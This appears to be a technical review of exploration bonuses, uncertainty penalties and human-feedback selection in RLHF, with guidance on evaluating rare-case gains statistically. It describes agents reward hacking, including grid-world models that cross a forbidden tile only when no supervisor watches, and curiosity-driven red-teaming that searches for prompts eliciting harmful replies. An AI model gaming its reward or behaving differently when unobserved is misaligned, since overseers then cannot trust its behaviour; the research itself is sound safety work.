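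Uncertainty in the reward model should count as a bonus when new feedback will correct the model, and as a penalty when the feedback is fixed. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) combines both in one method, VPO. When training collects new preferences, VPO pushes the reward model toward high estimates of what a policy could earn, and when it doesn't, toward low estimates. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, presents the choice as a sign in the formula, +1 for new data and −1 for fixed data.

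The check has to come before the policy has trained for long on the reward model's mistake. If the policy trains for thousands of steps between rounds of feedback, the reward model stays fixed for all of those steps, even though the designers would describe the whole process as collecting new data. The doctor also has to be able to tell that B is bad, because a check that repeats the reward model's mistake makes the system more confident in it.

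### Bonuses when people keep giving feedback

Methods that add a bonus usually work in rounds. In each round, the system fits a reward model to the preferences collected so far, trains the policy on it, generates new pairs of answers and collects preferences on them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the bonus makes the system overestimate uncertain rewards, so the policy generates answers whose rewards are uncertain and receives feedback on them.

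The bonus doesn't always have this effect. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, studied a common version that favors reward models under which some policy could score highly. They prove that, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, this bonus leads to exactly the same policies as no bonus.

Preferences determine only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the reward model can get the full bonus by adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question. This changes no preference and gives the policy no reason to explore. With several other penalties for leaving the reference model, the bonus discourages exploration by pushing the policy toward answers the reference model already writes often. Published methods have avoided the problem by using approximations that change the bonus.

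Li and colleagues' replacement, GEB, pays the policy for making the reference model's usual answers less likely. In the simplest version,

bonus = −(average probability the policy gives to answers drawn from the reference model)

This leaves more probability for rarer answers, both good and bad, and later preferences are needed to tell them apart. GEB treats an answer as uncertain if the reference model rarely generates it, rather than measuring the reward model's uncertainty. This is usually reasonable, but it would miss a common kind of answer that nobody had yet judged.

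The gains were modest. After three rounds of training without a bonus, a Mistral model beat its original version in 78.4% of comparisons. With three versions of GEB, it won 79.7% to 81.0%, and with three earlier bonuses, including VPO, it won 77.6% to 79.7%. A Llama model won 73.1% without a bonus, 74.3% to 75.0% with GEB and 71.6% to 74.2% with the earlier bonuses. Li and colleagues give no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

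The gains were larger on maths questions that the model had failed to solve in two attempts. Training on these questions with GEB raised pass@16 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 57.8% to between 64.6% and 65.8%. A program that checked answers supplied the preferences for this training. In the main experiments, a reward model replaced human judges, so no person was involved who could have noticed if exploration had found a fault in it.

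Chen and colleagues address a different difficulty, which is that some comparisons teach the system very little. In the standard model of preferences,

chance of preferring the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference in reward))

An answer whose reward is 5 higher than that of a weak opponent's answer beats it 99.3% of the time, and one whose reward is 6 higher beats it 99.8% of the time. Telling these two answers apart by their wins against that opponent would take roughly 2,000 comparisons each. If the two answers were compared directly, the better one would win 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough. Chen and colleagues therefore periodically replace the opponent with a recent policy, and base the bonus on the chance of winning instead of the reward. They report better results than methods that use earlier bonuses and methods that don't.

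*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also reports very large savings in feedback. Its method uses a network's estimates of its own uncertainty to choose the answers whose comparison should be most informative.

These methods still depend on good judges. Tuyls and colleagues say it is an open question how to encourage exploration and limit reward hacking when there is no rule to check answers.

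### Penalties when feedback is fixed

Disagreement between several models can also measure a reward model's uncertainty. Suppose eight reward models give a summary a score of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, for an average of 0.74. A cautious designer could use the lowest score, 0.1, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 0.11, so subtracting it once gives 0.63.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects all three rules:

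cautious reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

When β is very large, this equals the average score, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals

average − variance/(2β)

An optimistic version of the formula adds the same amount instead of subtracting it. With this version, B scores higher than A only if β is below about 0.44, so even an optimistic designer may choose A. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β that sets the penalty for leaving the reference model, which saves the designer from tuning another number. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

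The variance formula can be very inaccurate when the scores are far from normally distributed. For the ten scores above and a β of 0.05, it gives −0.40, which is lower than any of the models' scores, while the full formula gives 0.18. Variance estimates from small groups of models are also imprecise. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

The paper is theoretical, but it reviews earlier experiments. Hahami and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues (2024) reduced reward hacking with cautious rules, and that Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found much the same but warned that reward models can share faults. If all ten models have learned to favour tidy headings, they will agree about a tidy but inaccurate summary, so the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero.

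Other penalties take signals that researchers developed as curiosity bonuses and subtract them from the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that closely resembles the elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues. It lowers the reward for answers whose hidden states point in directions that were rare before reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues reverse random network distillation. They train a small predictor on typical answers and subtract its error from the reward model's score:

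cautious score = reward model's score − weight × prediction error

The predictor copies some of the reward model's hidden states instead of the output of a random network. With 512 answers per GSM8K question, the best accuracy was 81.0% with hidden states and 74.9% with a random network. Hidden states probably work better because they reflect features that the reward model uses for scoring, so the predictor's error shows when an answer is unusual in ways that affect the score.

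These are the accuracies when Yu and colleagues picked one of 512 answers to each question:

| How they picked the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest reward model score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest cautious score | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, ignoring the reward model | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model worked better still, and on GSM8K the reward model added less than a point. So most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers, and this reward model helped little in choosing among so many. The experiment also tested only selection among finished answers. A policy in training could learn to produce answers that fool both the reward model and the predictor.

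Penalizing unusual answers makes it harder to improve performance on rare cases. An excellent summary of the metabolic disease may look as unfamiliar as a bad one, so the penalty lowers both scores. Telling them apart requires more information about such summaries, such as doctors' judgments.

Caution early in training may also fail to prevent reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping reasoning models closer to their reference model while they trained on fixed data led to more reward hacking when they later trained on newly generated answers. The study measured uncertainty by how much three small reward models disagreed. Designers should test for reward hacking again after moving from fixed data to new data, even if the first stage was cautious.

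### Exploring to get out of a bad habit

Exploration can also help when a policy is stuck on an easy source of reward. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would rank relevant documents higher. The reward was NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the first ten results are ranked. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the original queries already scored 0.663. Many sensible rewrites scored lower, so the model learned to copy the original query.

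Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced a prompt that told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one with a prompt that encouraged it to try alternatives. They also subtracted a small penalty whenever the model's query was identical to the original:

| Condition | Queries changed | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt that allowed copying | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt that encouraged alternatives | 95.1% | 0.694 |
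| The same prompt plus a penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

Most of the improvement came from the new prompt. Adding the penalty nearly eliminated copying, but the search results were no better and perhaps slightly worse, which makes sense if some original queries were already the best available. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the penalty without the new prompt, so it might have had a larger effect by itself. A model can also avoid the penalty by changing one comma. The paper gives the size of the penalty as 0.05 in one place and 0.02 in another.

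Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had less success in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds described in text. The models trained on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted.

In a world called Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and the observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao then prompted the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut it settled on the same policy as before. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help either.

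Çağatan and Zhao also tried an entropy bonus on the model's choice of words. With a weight of 0.01, the models ended up with the same exploits. With a weight of 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and earned large negative rewards. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that these worlds require sticking with a different route for many steps, which varying individual words doesn't produce.

They call the shortcut a failure of exploration, but their description of the reward suggests that more exploration could fix only part of the problem. A model that explored thoroughly might learn to avoid the tile when the supervisor is present. But when the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so a model that tried both routes would probably keep using it.

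Boat Race, another of the grid worlds, has a similar problem. The agent should complete laps, but it earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao also tested a much larger model without training it. That model completed laps and earned 24 in observed reward and 48 in hidden reward. If those figures are comparable, a model that discovered laps would have gained only about two points of observed reward by switching to them.

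This may explain why the results differ from those of Wang and colleagues. Better search queries earned more of the existing reward, so training could reinforce them once the model tried them. Exploration gets a policy out of a bad habit only if the behaviour the designers want earns more reward, and otherwise someone has to correct the reward.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that exploration will work. In Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, most of the models treated water as the goal. Walking into the water ended the attempt and avoided the penalty for further steps, so they kept doing it. Reaching the real goal would have earned much more, but the weaker entropy bonus didn't help the models find it. In one training run, the largest model learned to reach the goal without any bonus.

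Çağatan and Zhao didn't test a count bonus or any other reward for new states, which might have worked better than entropy in Island Navigation. None of these experiments shows an exploration bonus causing an exploit in a large deployed model. General reports of reward hacking can't establish that link either, because models can learn exploits without a bonus, as those in the grid worlds did.

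## Finding hypothetical cases for people to inspect

Exploration can also help people find mistakes in a reward model. A separate search program can earn the bonus, instead of the system in training, by finding uncertain or unfamiliar cases. People judge those cases, and the system learns only from their judgements.

Suppose again that the hospital's reward model scores summary A at 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and summary B at 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.30. Suppose also that B's true score is 0.40.

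1. The search program earns the uncertainty of whatever it proposes, so it proposes B for 0.30 rather than A for 0.05.
2. A doctor reads B and judges it to be worth 0.40.
3. The hospital retrains the reward model on this judgement, and B's score falls to about 0.40.
4. The language model trains on the corrected scores, with no bonus, and learns to prefer A.

If the language model earned the bonus itself, training would favour B until a doctor checked it. The search program can still exploit its own bonus, for example by proposing a stream of vague summaries. That wastes the doctors' time, but it doesn't teach the language model to write vaguely. Even with this separation, the language model will learn to write summaries like B if the doctor wrongly approves it.

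### Labelling behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method of this kind for agents that act over many steps. A generative model first learns from recordings of an agent acting at random which situations are likely and what follows each action. A search program then uses this model to construct short episodes that never took place. A user labels each step of an episode as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model retrains on the labels.

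In each round, the program constructs one episode for each of four aims. These are the aims, with the episodes that resulted in a car-racing game:

| Aim | Reason for showing it to a person | Episode in the racing game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High predicted reward | The reward model may overrate it | The car drives down the road and turns |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour is rare in the recordings | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
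| High uncertainty | A label is likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High novelty | It differs from everything labelled so far | The car stands still |

The reward model consists of four networks. ReQueST measures uncertainty by how far each network's prediction is from the average prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two networks give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and two give it 10%, the average divergence is 0.37. If all four give it 50%, the divergence is 0.

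An episode can score well on any of these aims by being nonsense, so the search program maximises

score for the aim + λ × log(probability of the episode under the generative model)

A large λ keeps episodes realistic, and lowering it allows stranger ones. In the racing game, the search for novelty with λ set to 0 sent the car to the white void beyond the edge of the map.

When the user is satisfied with the reward model, an agent uses it to plan its actions. Like one of the four searches, the agent pursues high predicted reward, but it gets no reward for uncertainty or novelty.

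### What the simulated users taught

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, on steering a point around a trap to a goal, and on the racing game, with a program that knew the right answers in place of the user. They compared it with two simpler ways of choosing what to label, both of which used only real episodes from the training environment. In one, the agent sought the reward that the reward model currently predicted, and in the other it acted at random.

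In the steering task, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The other reward models didn't learn to recognise any, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The researchers set up this task so that the simpler methods would struggle. Agents started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test, while the search program could request labels for any position on the map. The digit task favored ReQueST in a similar way. The simpler methods could get labels only for the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but ReQueST's generative model was trained on all ten. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models from these two tasks in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes worse.

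The racing game is a fairer comparison because training and testing used the same starting positions. ReQueST still did better there, mainly because the car rarely left the road in real episodes. It also beat a method that labelled random episodes from the same generative model, so the gain didn't come only from having a simulator.

Removing one aim at a time showed that novelty was the least dependable. In the digit task, novelty helped at first, but later the reward model learned faster without it because the "novel" images kept showing the same few digits. Uncertainty mattered most in the steering task, and low predicted reward mattered most in the racing game because it supplied the missing examples of unsafe driving.

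Searching for cases with high predicted reward exposed a fault that could have led to reward hacking. In the steering task, the reward model predicted from the first labelled examples that moving up and to the right was good, even beyond the goal. The search program therefore proposed points in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, and the reward model stopped overrating them before any agent used it.

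### Real people and a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in an arena without walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and a network learned to simulate the arena from their recordings. Contractors then spent another ten hours judging 700 short simulated clips by drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

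The resulting agent ate two apples per attempt on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring.

A second arena tested whether agents would tamper with their reward. The ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, so it learned to push them apart and collect high reward without doing the task. The ReQueST agent got its reward from the model of human judgements instead, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

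Human judgements also made reward hacking possible. The contractors gave more reward the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues had to add a hard-coded reward of 100 for eating the apple.

Rare events were also a problem. In a version where contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. The reward model learned so little from those clips that the agent ate barely one apple per attempt.

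This study supports using hypothetical cases more than it supports using curiosity. The search program chose 200 of the 700 clips for high or low predicted reward and none for uncertainty or novelty. The main comparisons also didn't replace those 200 with additional random clips, so they can't show how much the search added.

### Comparing imagined alternatives

Newer methods often ask people to compare two episodes, which is easier than scoring every step. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual reasoning to choose the pairs. It samples several preferences that fit a person's answers so far, works out the best episode if each were the true preference, and shows the person the pair with the highest expected information gain.

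Suppose a delivery robot's owner is equally likely to mind or not mind it crossing grass. Asking the owner to choose between a short route over grass and a longer paved one gives 1 bit of information about this preference if they always answer according to it, and about 0.19 bits if they do so only 75% of the time. If the short route has no grass, both preferences favour the same route, so the answer gives no information. CRED therefore also searches over imagined environments, for example by changing gravel to grass, to find one where the preferences lead to different routes.

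Tung and colleagues report that CRED learned people's preferences more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods. The method assumes that a preference is a weighted sum of features that someone has listed, such as path length and terrain. If the owner actually cares about noise, and noise isn't on the list, no choice of routes will reveal that.

People can also overlook a feature that is on the list. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) focus comparisons on features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tell the person what to look at. In simulation, focusing the comparisons improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, focusing the comparisons and telling people what to look at each helped, and doing both helped more.

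Estimating a large reward model's uncertainty takes a lot of computation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation by tracking uncertainty over a small set of directions in which the network's parameters can vary. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which collects preferences about language-model answers, keeps a large language model fixed and trains several small reward predictors on top of it. It uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty.

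### Small changes that alter a prediction

A search program can also look for faults in an existing classifier. *ReLAX* starts from one row of a data table and changes one feature at a time until the classifier's prediction changes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for changing the prediction, minus a penalty for how far the row has moved from the original. Because most sequences of changes never earn this reward, random network distillation adds a bonus for unfamiliar rows and unfamiliar changes. The agent can alter each feature only once, so it can't keep collecting the bonus by changing a value back and forth.

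On sonar readings with 60 features each, the agent could change at most five features. A version tuned to each example changed a neural network's prediction in 90% of cases, compared with 62% and 60% for two earlier methods. The paper doesn't include a test of the agent without the novelty bonus, so it's unclear how much the bonus contributed to this result.

The paper also applied the method to a classifier that predicted whether a country had a high risk of death from COVID-19. For 16 high-risk countries, changing an average of 1.67 features was enough to alter the prediction. One suggested change was a smaller urban population. The paper treats this as possible advice to governments, but a change that alters the prediction wouldn't necessarily prevent deaths.

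The examples are more useful for inspecting the classifier. If changing only the ward switched the prediction from the metabolic disease to high blood pressure, a doctor could say that the ward shouldn't matter. The hospital could then add the altered record to the training data with the correct code. ReLAX only finds the example, so someone else has to judge it and retrain the classifier.

### Writing varied tests for language models

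Developers test language models for harmful replies before releasing them, and some train a second model to write the test prompts. The second model earns reward when a classifier rates the reply to its prompt as harmful. Once it finds a few prompts that work, it earns no extra reward for finding different ones, so it keeps writing similar prompts.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning, along with an entropy bonus. In a text-completion task, the prompts became more varied and still provoked about as many replies that the classifier rated as toxic. In two experiments on instruction-following models, both variety and the number of such replies increased. Making the prompt-writing model's word choices more random also increased variety, but by much less.

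Hong and colleagues judged variety by wording and meaning, the same properties that earned the bonus, so the gain in variety is partly built into the measurement. A bonus for new wording alone also increased the variety of meaning, which is better evidence. But neither measure counts distinct faults, and a hundred varied prompts might all expose the same one.

The classifier can also be wrong. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that led a safety-trained version of Llama 2 to give replies rated as toxic, although its developers had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a fixed set of prompts. But the four replies shown in the main text are polite and confused rather than toxic. One tells the user that they are a language model and so can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave it a 94% chance of being toxic. Some of the 196 are probably false alarms, so a developer who trained on the classifier's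 ratings without reading the replies would train the model on those mistakes.

The bonus also needs a carefully chosen weight, or novelty can outweigh the aim of finding harmful replies. As printed, the term for similarity in meaning adds up a prompt's similarity to every earlier prompt instead of averaging it, so with the same average similarity, it would be 100 times larger after 10,000 prompts than after 100.

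Some faults, such as crashes, are easier to verify because a simulator can usually detect them without relying on a classifier. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) uses novelty to generate scenarios for game-playing, driving and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and reports finding considerably more crashes than the best earlier method.

### Labels that teach the system nothing

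The main objection to searching for uncertain cases is that the system may be unable to learn many of them. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight methods of choosing examples to label, including by uncertainty, disagreement and diversity. They used five models and four datasets of questions about images. None of the methods consistently beat choosing at random, and some did worse.

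To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained models on all the examples and recorded the probability they gave each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples in these datasets, the probability stayed low throughout. Some of these questions required reading a word in the picture, which the models couldn't do. Others needed outside knowledge or were vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The selection methods chose many of these examples early and moved on to easier ones only as fewer hard ones remained.

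When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the examples that looked least learnable, the selection methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less. This is strong evidence that the unlearnable examples caused the failure, but a designer couldn't use this method directly, because the researchers needed the labels to decide which examples to remove.

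The same thing could happen with the hospital's 100,000 uncoded notes. Suppose 200 describe the metabolic disease and 30,000 can't be coded correctly without a scan that the program doesn't have. If the program is equally uncertain about both groups and certain about the rest, choosing 1,000 notes to label by uncertainty would pick about 7 metabolic notes, compared with about 2 if the notes were chosen at random. But the other 993 or so would be notes that the program can't learn to code.

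### Choosing cases for what their labels can teach

The reply to this objection is to choose cases by how much their labels would improve the system. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate learnable examples from unlearnable ones, and updating it after each round of labeling. This resembles learning progress, which rewards a fall in error instead of a high error.

Carefully choosing which cases people label can save a lot of labeling. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) taught a controller from 20 chosen comparisons that performed about as well as one taught from 280. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a method for choosing pairs of language-model answers, with a guarantee on the number of labels it needs.

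The hospital could start by having coders label 50 notes from each uncertain group, then retrain the program and measure its error on other notes from each group. If the error falls from 60% to 45% on the metabolic notes but stays at 80% on the notes that depend on scans, the coders should label more metabolic notes next.

Fifty labels may be too few for some rare diseases, so a group that shows no improvement may still be learnable. What the program can learn also depends on the information it is given. More labels won't help with the scan notes, but attaching the radiologist's report might.

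## Checking whether rare cases improved

Suppose the error on metabolic notes falls from 60% to 45% after the hospital adds a curiosity bonus. The bonus may have caused the fall, but longer training, a lucky run or an easy set of test notes could also explain it. To rule these out, the designers need to plan a comparison before they train anything.

### Choosing the rare groups first

Before seeing the results, the designers should write down which cases count as rare and which comparisons they will make. If they choose the groups afterward, they can nearly always find one that improved. With 20 independent groups and no real effect, tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will flag at least one group about 64% of the time. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed rate by the number of tests,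 so the threshold for each of 20 tests would be 0.25%.

The definition of a rare group shouldn't depend on the bonus. The hospital could count a code as rare if it has fewer than 50 training notes. If it instead used the notes with the highest novelty scores, it would be testing the program on the notes the bonus already favours.

For a language model, a rare problem might be one that the original model seldom solves. But a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. If the designers pick the problems with no successes and test them again, some will appear to improve without any training. To measure the effect of training, they need to compare the trained model's answers with fresh answers from the original model.

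### What to compare the bonus with

The score should be the task reward alone, on cases the system has not trained on. The designers then need several versions of the system, each trained with the same amount of computing:

| Training reward | What the curiosity bonus shows by beating it |
| --- | --- |
| Task reward only | Ordinary training would not have produced the whole gain |
| Task reward with more weight on rare cases | Simple reweighting would not have been enough |
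| Task reward plus the same bonuses, shuffled | Extra noise in the reward doesn't explain the gain |
| Task reward plus a random bonus for certain states | Pushing the system toward arbitrary places isn't enough |

Shuffling the bonuses keeps their sizes but breaks their link with novelty. In GRPO, the designers should shuffle them among answers to the same question, and only among the correct answers if only those can earn the bonus.

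The last control is harder to beat. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave agents a random reward that depended on what the agents observed. They drew a new reward function for each attempt and gave the policy an input identifying it. Across 57 Atari games, this did better on average than random network distillation. If a bonus beats shuffled rewards but not this control, it may help only by sending the agent to varied places, and the designer could then skip measuring novelty.

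Random rewards can also raise a test score for reasons unrelated to exploration. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards replaced the task reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found this contrast between Qwen and Llama.

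One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers dispute this explanation, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some found no consistent gain from random rewards. Whatever the cause, a designer can guard against misleading results by using more than one model family and test questions newer than the models.

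Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, provide a good example of matching the amount of training. Their method trains one model, the explorer, with a novelty bonus for right answers. A second model, the student, learns from a selection of the explorer's right answers and then trains on the task reward alone. The explorer gets 200 steps of reinforcement learning and the student 100, so the ordinary system gets 300. They also trained an ordinary system for four times as long. These are the averages for Qwen3-1.7B on five maths benchmarks:

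| Training | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Task reward, 300 steps | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Task reward plus novelty bonus, 300 steps | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Task reward, 1,200 steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The row for 1,200 steps makes it unlikely that the method did better only because of extra training. The amounts of training don't match exactly, because the 300 steps don't include the student's training on up to 500 of the explorer's answers per round. Accuracy fell by about half a point when the bonus was added directly, which could easily be chance.

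### Why two more correct answers out of 40 prove little

Suppose the program trained on the plain task reward codes 28 of 40 metabolic test notes correctly, and the program trained with the bonus codes 30. That is a rise of 5 points, from 70% to 75%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share correct and n is the number of cases. It is 7.2 points for the first program and 6.8 for the second. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(7.2² + 6.8²), or about 10 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 25.

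*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the two systems case by case, which cancels out the variation from notes that are easy or hard for both programs. If the bonus program gets three notes right that the other missed, and misses one that the other got right, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 10 points to 5. If the programs differ on twelve notes, with seven gained and five lost, the standard error is 8.7 points, because pairing helps less when the programs disagree more.

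Neither result is convincing. In the first, only four notes changed, and if each change were equally likely to favour either program, at least three would favour the bonus program 31% of the time.

The same approach shows how many cases the hospital would need:

cases = 7.85 × variance of the difference / gain²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, with a 5% false-alarm rate. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, the hospital would need about 1,250 cases for each program if it tested them on different notes. If it tested both on the same notes, it would need about 310 cases if the programs differed on 10% of the notes, and about 930 if they differed on 30%.

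Even 310 is more than the hospital has, since its 100,000 uncoded notes probably include only about 200 metabolic ones. The hospital could combine several rare diseases into one group, but the group average might hide that the program got worse on one of them.

Generating several answers to each case makes smaller gains detectable by reducing the effect of randomness in the system's responses. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, it would fall from about 30 points to 17 with 40 cases. No number of answers would bring it below about 15, because more answers don't make the 40 cases more representative.

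Related cases also provide less evidence than independent ones. If several notes describe the same patient, the program will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage.

The usual formula is also unreliable for small groups. If a program codes 20 of 20 notes correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero. A Wilson interval avoids this problem and runs from 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that Wilson intervals are among the best for right-or-wrong scores in small samples.

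### Training each version several times

All these calculations treat the two programs as fixed. Training involves random choices, which are set by a number called the seed, so the hospital would get different programs if it trained each of them again.

Variation between random seeds can be larger than the effect under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one version of a language model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any tested change to the data or method. This invalidated five conclusions that had already been written down.

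*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many training runs each version would need, based on variation measured in reinforcement learning:

| Gain to detect | Training runs of each version |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Steadier training would need fewer runs, so the designers should measure the variation in their own system first.

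When a trained model's answers vary, it needs to be tested repeatedly, though this doesn't replace training it again. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that the same model's scores on small maths tests could vary by as much as 15 points between runs. They recommend at least ten runs on such tests. When they retested published models under standard conditions, several trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B showed no significant improvement over it, though DeepScaleR did.

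A null test can check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one that compares two samples from the same model. The hospital could split its training runs without a bonus into two sets and compare them as if one set had received the bonus. If the test often finds a difference, the error ranges are too narrow. A positive control checks whether the procedure misses real improvements. For example, the procedure should detect the improvement in a program trained on many extra metabolic notes.

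### Common cases and the worst group

A system that improves on rare cases may get worse on common ones. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that exploration bonuses improved scores on games that are hard to explore but typically lowered them on easier ones. Performance can also drop on other tasks. When Punjwani and Goldblum added a novelty bonus directly to the reward, the model became better at maths than the original but worse on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. The drops were modest, but a maths test alone would not have revealed them.

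An average over rare groups can hide a failure in one of them, so the designers should also report the worst group's score. Suppose one training run produces a program that scores 60% on disease A and 80% on disease B, and a second run produces one that scores 80% on A and 60% on B. Each disease averages 70% across the runs, but each program does badly on one of them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) finds the worst group within each run before averaging, which gives 60%. This figure is more useful to a hospital that will use only one of the programs.

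The lowest score among several small groups will be low partly by chance. If a program has a true accuracy of 70% on each of ten diseases and the hospital tests 40 notes per disease, the lowest score will average about 59%. The designers should therefore compare the program's lowest score with that of the version without a bonus, rather than with 70%.

Many groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of medical prediction, only 57 of 156 patient groups had enough cases for an adequate test. *meval* (2025), a software package for comparing groups, lets the user set a minimum group size. A minimum keeps unreliable scores out of a report, but it can also remove the rarest cases, so it may be better to list those groups with their wide error ranges.

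### Testing the winner again

Designers usually try several bonuses or weights and keep the one that scores best. That score is likely to be too high, because luck helps a version win. If 120 equally good rewards were each scored with a standard error of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.13 above the true value on average.

Metoyer's search for intrinsic rewards shows why a retest matters. Each of two search methods tried 120 rewards, training agents with three seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retested the three best rewards from each method with ten new seeds per task. The scores are average success rates over training:

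| Search method | Score in the search | Score on new seeds | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

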